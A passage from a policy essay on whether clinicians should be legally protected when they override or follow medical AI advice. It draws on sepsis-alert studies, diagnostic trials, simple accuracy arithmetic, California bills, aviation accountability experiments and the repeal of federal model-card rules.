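In the last of these studies, the difference between the physicians with AI and the AI alone could easily be chance. Everett and colleagues had designed their tool to compare the physician's assessment with its own, point out disagreements and comment on both assessments. They did so because of a disappointing trial in 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model scored 76 percent in that trial and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone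 scored 16 points more than the unaided group. Helping physicians examine a disagreement may therefore reduce unwarranted overrides, although the newer trial did not compare the two designs directly.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was stronger than the human, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the human was stronger, they did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone. People seem to be better at using advice from a weaker AI than at deferring to a stronger one.

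One reason is that people misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. In a radiology experiment that the same paper cites, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although both opinions are often based on the same scan. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who weighed the two opinions perfectly would never do worse than either alone. When people make realistic errors in weighing them, a more capable AI can outperform the team. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4o alone beats the human-AI team, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8b is close to the point where the team does best.

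### Sepsis alerts on the ward

In hospitals it is harder to tell which overrides were mistakes, because clinicians sometimes dismiss alerts they don't disagree with. In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment. They also dismissed alerts when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, had something more urgent to do, or were not responsible for the patient. Counting all of these dismissals as overrides would overstate how often clinicians rejected the AI's judgment.

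Many sepsis alerts are also false. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which a widely used model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88 percent of the time, but patients might die because she dismissed the other 12 percent.

The same review describes a study at five hospitals of TREWS, a better sepsis system that asks clinicians to confirm its alerts. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, so the difference may partly reflect easier cases or better-staffed wards. If prompt confirmation caused even half the difference, ignoring correct alerts would lead to about one or two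 more deaths per hundred patients with sepsis.

Hospitals sometimes let staff mute alerts for a time to reduce alert fatigue. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this for the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, the health records company. With muting, the model's score fell to 0.53 on a measure of how well it separates patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alarm, and muting it hid the alerts that followed. A nurse who reasonably overrides one alert can therefore miss a later, correct one because it never appears.

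### When overrides improve on the AI

Whether overrides help patients overall depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the chance that the clinician corrects wrong advice, and *u* the chance that she rejects right advice. Assume that rejecting right advice always produces a wrong decision. The accuracy of the clinician and the AI together is then:

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and the clinician corrects 40 percent of its errors and rejects 5 percent of its right advice. For 1,000 patients, the AI gives 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. The clinician corrects 40 of the wrong ones but rejects 45 of the right ones, so 895 patients get the right decision, five fewer than with the AI alone.

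Overrides improve on the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *au*, or equivalently if *c*/*u* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). In this example, right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so the clinician would need to be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice and correct it as she is to reject right advice. She is only eight times as likely, so her overrides do not improve on the AI.

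A study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, allows a rough estimate of all three numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners rejected correct AI advice and made a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. If that is a share of all 1,034 decisions, like the paper's other figures, this happened about 165 times. They reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice only 55 times. The AI was therefore right about 85 percent of the time, and the examiners who used it about 74 percent. They corrected 36 percent of its errors and rejected 19 percent of its right advice. The first rate was 1.9 times the second, but it had to be 5.7 times the second for the examiners to match the AI's accuracy.

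Experts in that study were also more likely than non-experts to switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with them. The researchers suggest the cause was algorithm aversion, a distrust of machine advice.

Clinicians who reject wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer, so their rejection rate can overstate *c*. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected about 70 percent of its wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases and was more accurate than they were, which is possible only if they replaced its wrong diagnosis with the right one less than about 37 percent of the time. So roughly half or more of their justified rejections led to another wrong diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians avoided the AI's wrong diagnosis in 22 of 51 consultations,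 or 43 percent, but they may have made a different wrong diagnosis in some of those 22. A *c* of 0.4 therefore looks fairly generous for a difficult diagnosis.

Other errors are easier to correct. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually caught these when overseeing the model. A typical error was describing a feature as mentioned in a heart scan report when it was not, which a cardiologist can check by reading the report.

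### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts every wrong decision equally. For Melissa Beebe's patient, acting on a false sepsis alert meant an unnecessary blood draw, but dismissing a true one could have meant death. If missing sepsis is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the ratio *c*/*u* has to be 20 times as high. For a model whose alerts are right 12 percent of the time, the required ratio rises from 0.14 to 2.7, so a nurse who correctly dismisses 60 percent of the false alerts can dismiss at most 22 percent of the true ones. The weights can also favour overriding, as when the fluids that the protocol required could have seriously harmed Adam Hart's patient.

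A second omission is information that the clinician has and the AI lacks. An AI that is right for 90 percent of all patients might be right for only 40 percent of those with leukaemia. Overrides help those patients if the nurse's chance of correcting wrong advice is more than two-thirds of the chance of rejecting right advice, and almost any nurse could meet that standard. A sepsis model's average accuracy was therefore not a good reason for Beebe to ignore what she knew about her patient.

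In most of the experiments, the doctors and the AI worked from the same written case, and someone had already selected the relevant facts for it. The "AI alone" results therefore probably overestimate how well the AI would do without a clinician to gather the facts.

Rejecting correct advice does not always lead to a wrong decision. Two treatments may both be acceptable, or the patient may prefer the one the AI didn't recommend. An override can also be temporary. A nurse who declines to act on a sepsis alert but checks the patient again half an hour later may still catch the sepsis, though with some delay.

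### Could protecting overrides harm patients?

In the California Hospital Association's letter to senators, the coalition against AB 2575 complained that the bill would let workers "subjectively determine" whether to use potentially life-saving AI output. The evidence partly supports this objection. Skilled doctors do reject correct advice, and when the system is accurate, their unwarranted overrides can outnumber the useful ones.

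But the objection assumes that the bad overrides added by protection would outweigh the good ones. Suppose that, in the example of the AI that is right 90 percent of the time, protection made clinicians reject 6 percent of its right advice instead of 5. To compensate, they would have to correct 49 percent of its errors instead of 40. That would be hard to achieve if the new overrides were no better chosen than the old ones, but quite possible if they came mainly from nurses like Beebe, who had a specific reason to think the AI was wrong and complied only because they feared punishment. For a sepsis model whose alerts are mostly false, a much smaller improvement would be enough.

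Capitol Weekly reported that Liz Ortega, the bill's author, responded to the hospitals by saying that nurses "must still follow the standard of care". Her response answers the objection as it applies to careless overrides, but not as it applies to reasonable mistakes, which the bill would have protected.

The examiners in the Barrett's study rejected nearly a fifth of the AI's correct advice. It would be hard to call a mistake negligent when trained examiners make it that often. The standard of care also applies to each decision separately, so a nurse could have a defensible reason for each of twenty overrides and still do worse overall than if she had followed the AI every time. The hospitals were therefore right that the bill could have harmed some patients.

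Hospitals could also reduce that harm without punishment by having nurses alert a physician when they override the AI, because the physician can reverse a mistaken override. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that a nurse's duty to advocate for patients includes alerting doctors when the nurse thinks something would not benefit the patient. If the physician reversed half of the unwarranted overrides in the example and mistakenly reversed a tenth of the warranted ones, joint accuracy would rise from 0.895 to about 0.914, which is better than the AI alone. AB 2575 would probably have let hospitals require nurses to alert a physician in this way.

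### As the systems become more accurate

If clinicians keep correcting 40 percent of the AI's errors and rejecting 5 percent of its correct advice, their overrides will become less useful as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy with the clinician | Ratio *c*/*u* needed to match the AI | Most right advice she can reject if she corrects 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% | 4 | 10% |
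| 90% | 89.5% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 99 | 0.4% |

The clinician and the AI together still become more accurate with each row, so patients benefit from the better AI even though her overrides cancel some of the improvement. In practice, she may correct a smaller share of the AI's errors as they become rarer, because people tend to miss what they seldom see. She may also come to trust the AI more and reject less of its correct advice. The models in these experiments, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the most capable, so the bottom rows may soon be more relevant than the top ones for many written diagnoses.

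Sepsis alerts will probably change more slowly, because most patients on a ward don't have sepsis. Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 have it, and a much better model detects 45 of them while wrongly flagging only 5 percent of the rest. It would still raise about 48 false alerts along with the 45 true ones, so nurses would have good reason to keep questioning it. But if missing sepsis is still 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, a nurse who correctly dismissed 60 percent of the false alerts would do more harm than good by also dismissing more than about 3 percent of the true ones. With the older model, that limit was 22 percent.

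## Would legal protection change how clinicians use AI advice?

Legal protection would probably change how clinicians use AI advice a little, mostly among nurses who doubt some of the advice but follow it because they fear their employer. No study appears to have measured how often clinicians overrode AI before and after a law protected them, so the evidence is indirect. The survey of New Mexico nurses came a year after the state's safe harbour law, but had no earlier figures for comparison. A better test may soon be possible in California, where AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals that already log responses to alerts could compare override rates in the months before and after that date. They would also need data from hospitals in another state, since a software update can change how often nurses override.

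The National Nurses United survey suggests roughly how many nurses a protection might reach. About 160 respondents, or 16 percent, said both that AI had prompted them to make choices against their patients' interests and that they couldn't override it or needed permission to do so. If only half of them knew about the law, as in New Mexico, it could directly affect about 8 percent of respondents. That may be too high, because nurses worried about AI were probably more likely to answer the survey, and some who knew about the law would still be afraid to use it.

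Doctors seem to need the protection less than nurses do, since they override most drug interaction warnings without any special law to protect them. But a doctor who dismisses a drug warning is usually going against only the software's advice, while a nurse who ignores a sepsis alert may also be defying a protocol and the charge nurse who enforces it.

### Does fear of liability push clinicians towards the AI or away from it?

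In theory, concern about liability could make clinicians either more or less likely to follow AI advice. A doctor who has read the eight-case analysis would follow AI when it recommends customary care and ignore it otherwise. One who has read the experiments with mock jurors would worry more about rejecting AI advice. A third might avoid optional AI tools so that no AI advice could be raised in a lawsuit.

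There is little evidence on which of these happens. The ten physicians in the 2025 interview study worried about liability, but interviews can't show whether such worries change decisions. A doctor who says she fears a lawsuit may still follow the software at the end of a long shift.

Fear of losing a job can't explain all of the deference researchers have observed, since participants in experiments had no job at stake. Lange, a researcher, offered a simpler explanation to *Managed Healthcare Executive* (2026), saying that when a fluent system gives a reasonable-sounding recommendation, "the cognitive cost of disagreeing with it is considerable", especially on a busy shift. A ban on retaliation would not reduce that mental effort.

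Some people may also defer to AI to avoid responsibility. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, mentions this as one possible cause of over-reliance. A clinician may want to share responsibility for a hard decision even if nobody would punish her for it. She might therefore keep deferring under a law that protected only overrides, and defer more under one that also excused her for following bad advice.

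An employment protection would do little for a doctor whose main fear is a malpractice suit. If that fear makes her avoid AI, AB 2575 would have given her no reason to start using it.

### Does accountability make people check?

Protecting clinicians who follow AI advice raises a harder question than protecting those who override it. If people check a machine's advice because they will be held responsible for the result, a law that protects them from liability could make them check less. The main experiments on this come from aviation.

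*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target and watched several gauges during simulated flights. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges were always right. Even so, the students followed the aid in an average of 3.92 of the six cases where it contradicted the gauges, and only one student never followed it in those cases. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

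The students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82 percent reliable when it was 94 percent reliable. They still followed it without looking at the gauges, so telling clinicians to be sceptical of AI may not be enough. Overall, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

*Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

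Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots in a flight simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

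Pilots may have gained nothing from extra accountability because they already had plenty of it. Clinicians already answer to their patients, their colleagues and a licensing board, so removing the threat of discipline from an employer might change their behaviour less than it would change a student's. But the experiment only added accountability, and people may respond more strongly to losing it than to gaining it.

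*Check the box!* also tested the idea on people choosing between job applicants with an AI system's help. They checked the system's output more when told that it could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, warns that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people and may not carry over to modern technology. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with clinicians.

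The results suggest that AB 2575's protection for reliance would have done little harm. Because the bill kept the duty to exercise independent judgment, a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who followed an alert without checking the patient. The protection would mainly have helped a nurse who checked the patient, had no good reason to disagree with the advice, and followed it, only for it to turn out wrong. If she were punished, other nurses would learn that careful checking doesn't protect them.

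The broader immunity that PASNAP wants is riskier, unless a legislature made it depend on some evidence of a check.

What the hospital holds clinicians accountable for also matters. In the 2000 experiment, accountability for accuracy and overall performance was beneficial. Ranking nurses by how quickly they act on alerts, or how often they accept them, rewards obedience, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this would make nurses better at catching errors.

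### The "superhuman" dilemma

Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *JAMA Health Forum* that hospitals and courts expect doctors to know exactly when to trust AI and when to reject it. People can blame a doctor for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. Christopher Myers, a co-author, calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

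Under the formula for joint accuracy, clinicians are expected to correct every wrong recommendation and reject no right ones. The examiners in the Barrett's oesophagus study fell far short of both standards.

Malpractice law doesn't officially demand perfection, so a doctor who made an understandable mistake should have a defence. The dilemma comes more from how people apply the standard of care than from the standard itself. Juries, managers and licensing boards judge the case after the outcome is known, when it is obvious which advice was wrong.

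A law that protects only overrides would leave clinicians unprotected when they follow AI advice, and might make them too quick to reject it. A nurse who knows that her employer can punish her for following the AI but not for rejecting it has a reason to reject it whenever she is unsure. This is a good reason for AB 2575 to have covered both following and overriding, provided that nurses still have to check the AI's advice.

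*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on human decisions with AI, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on that distinction. Employment protection mainly helps clinicians act on the distinction.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks lawmakers put too much faith in the people who supervise algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require such supervision. These policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people often can't. The policies therefore prevent less harm than promised. Worse, they make faulty tools seem safe enough to adopt and let sellers and agencies avoid responsibility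 when something goes wrong.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

His argument applies well to some rules on clinical AI. A California hospital could buy a poor sepsis model, tell its nurses that they are free to disagree, and cite that freedom as a reasonable step under AB 1979. The FDA's exemption for software whose advice a professional can review doesn't require proof that professionals catch its errors.

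One reply is that clinicians often know things the software doesn't, as Adam Hart did. A government official reviewing an algorithm's decision may have only the file the algorithm used.

People's ability to catch errors also varies a great deal. Intensive care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses in a simulation, but the median reader in the NHS study overlooked most of the cancers that the AI had missed. This supports Green's remedy more than it refutes him, because he asks for evidence that a particular kind of oversight works. A hospital could have that evidence for a dosing tool but not for a mammography tool.

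A right to override AI advice also differs from a duty to oversee it. AB 2575 did not treat the nurse as a reason to trust the software, and the other half of the bill would have limited how far developers and hospitals could blame her. Green's complaint about avoided responsibility therefore applies less to AB 2575 than to AB 1979, which has no such limit.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from human weakness and would remove the clinician from some decisions. Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI should complement physicians' reasoning, not replace it. That is a statement of principle and doesn't rebut the evidence that physicians can make outcomes worse. But this evidence comes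 mostly from prepared cases, so it is a weak basis for removing a clinician who can see the patient.

A third response is to stop making compensation depend on blame. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* accepts that hospitals can reduce automation bias but can't reliably eliminate it. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who assesses a patient with chest pain and then consults an AI system she has been told to trust. Under a no-fault scheme, a patient harmed by wrong advice wouldn't have to prove that the doctor was careless, which would spare both of them a lawsuit. It would also remove one of the developer's reasons to improve the system, unless the scheme charged developers for the harm their products caused.

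### Time to disagree

Green told the Financial Times in February 2025 that one practical reason oversight of algorithms fails is that the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). He was discussing the algorithms Google uses to protect Gmail from spam, but clinicians on a hospital ward have the same problem.

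Checking takes time that few hospitals set aside. If a nurse gets 20 alerts in a 12-hour shift and needs three minutes to check each patient and chart, the checks take an hour. Without that hour, she has to check less carefully or neglect something else, whatever the law allows her to do. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that automation bias is more likely under time pressure or a high workload. It also points out the irony that hospitals often buy AI to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

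Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* blames the organisation more than the individual. When managers set productivity targets and the software is usually helpful, accepting its output becomes routine.

The direct evidence that more time would help is weaker than these arguments suggest. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts give up correct judgments more often. Extra time is more likely to help a nurse who has a doubt and wants to examine the patient before deciding, but it may be of little use to someone who doesn't suspect a problem.

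Under AB 1979, California's nurses could argue for more time to check AI advice, because a hospital that gives them none has arguably not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment. To make sure nurses have that time, a legislature could require hospitals to include the work of checking AI when they decide how many nurses a ward needs.

### What clinicians can find out about the tool

A federal rule that gave hospitals more information about their AI tools is about to end. Since January 2025, makers of certified health records software have had to publish 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, such as sepsis alerts. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and the data the developer used to train and test it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

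On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued its final rule repealing both requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the removal of these "model cards" and an expected saving of $1.55 billion from the whole rule. ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule takes effect on 28 December, apart from a few provisions that follow on 1 January (GAO report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

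ONC's 2026 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and increase competition. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for dropping the label: clinicians rarely opened it during care, the cost of complying discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. When ONC first proposed the change, it cited a lack of evidence that the label was clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

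The first reason is probably true but proves little. The old rule let developers put the information behind a link, and a nurse with a deteriorating patient won't follow a link to read about training data. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the model card, and some pointed out that its real readers were the staff who choose software and monitor its safety. The California Attorney General (2026) also objected in February, comparing the card to a nutrition label.

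A label can help even if nobody reads it at the bedside. In Beebe's case, if a label had stated that the developer never tested the model on patients with leukaemia, a hospital committee could have exempted oncology wards from the protocol before any alert appeared.

The FDA and the discrimination rule only partly fill the gap, since neither deals with an exempt tool that is simply inaccurate. California's nurses also lost the alternative in August, when legislators deleted AB 2575's disclosure duties. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will generally have to demand it in its contract. A large hospital group can probably do that, but a small clinic may lack the bargaining power, and nothing guarantees that either will share the information with its nurses.

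Clinicians may benefit more from information that appears with the recommendation. In the trial of 72 doctors, participants scored higher when they were shown how reliable the advice was. In the hiring experiment, information about errors made people check more. Explanations are less dependable. Tech Policy Press reports that they help mainly when reading one is easier than doing the task unaided and when the user has a real incentive to check. Lange argues that the system should show its uncertainty so that doctors don't have to keep second-guessing software that sounds certain. He and his colleagues have designed BODHI, a framework to make language models ask for more context and hedge more often.

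If clinicians had a protected right to override AI recommendations, this kind of information would help them use that right as intended, because it would give them a reason to doubt one recommendation rather than all of them.

### Deciding first, and overriding without a struggle

A hospital can ask clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This gives them a legal advantage, because the hospital could hardly accuse a clinician of failing to exercise independent judgment if the chart shows that she recorded her assessment before the alert.

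The record can also show how AI advice changes clinicians' minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, their reasons were fairly evenly split: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. The researchers suggest that this may be passive reassurance without a second look at the image, which can happen even when clinicians decide before seeing the AI's advice.

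Requiring clinicians to make a judgment before they see the AI's advice may also reduce accuracy when the AI is usually right, as the experiment by Everett and colleagues suggested, so requiring it everywhere would be a mistake. It makes most sense where errors are dangerous and a clinician can form a view quickly, such as when choosing a drug dose. It works poorly for an alert that interrupts a nurse, because the alert itself gives her the AI's advice.

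Screen design can also strongly influence what doctors do without any change in the law, as the hospital that compared mandatory drug alerts with warnings and reminders showed. If a nurse can accept a sepsis alert with one click but has to choose a reason, type a comment and phone a physician to reject it, she will reject fewer alerts even if her employer never punishes an override.

Doctors dismiss many drug warnings out of habit, so making overrides effortless would not solve the problem either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses "epistemic friction", a small obstacle that makes a person stop and think before accepting a conclusion. A hospital could apply it evenly by asking clinicians for one sentence of reasoning whether they accept or reject a high-risk recommendation. It would have to do this sparingly, or clinicians would type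 the same sentence every time.

### Counting both kinds of error

Hospitals often track how frequently staff override alerts because the software records it automatically, but the override rate alone is almost useless. Suppose two wards each receive 100 sepsis alerts in a month. On each ward, 12 of the alerts are correct, the same share as for the widely used model described earlier, and the nurses dismiss 70.

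| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 70 | 70 |
| False alerts dismissed, out of 88 | 66 | 60 |
| False alerts acted on | 22 | 28 |
| True alerts dismissed, out of 12 | 4 | 10 |
| True alerts acted on | 8 | 2 |

The wards have the same override rate, but nurses on Ward B dismiss ten of the twelve true alerts. They also act on more false ones, so they do worse on both true and false alerts. To discover this, the hospital has to find out which patients had sepsis and compare that with what the nurses did. It also has to look for patients who had sepsis without any alert, since they don't appear in the table.

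Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how informative such records can be. The pilot uses AI in six states to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58 percent of the AI's refusals (22 of every 38). This rate doesn't measure how often the reviewers were right. The figures are public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

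Monitoring will depend more on hospitals after 28 December, when federal certification rules stop requiring developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. There is no good evidence yet that monitoring both kinds of error reduces either, but without monitoring, hospitals can't know whether a new protection has led to more good overrides, more bad ones or no change.

Records of overrides could also discourage the decisions that a law was meant to protect. A nurse may stop disagreeing with the software if she knows that her manager receives a monthly list of her disagreements. The Right to Override Act's limits on sharing such data would reduce that risk. A hospital could still report errors to its managers by ward and tool, and tell each nurse privately how her own decisions turned out.
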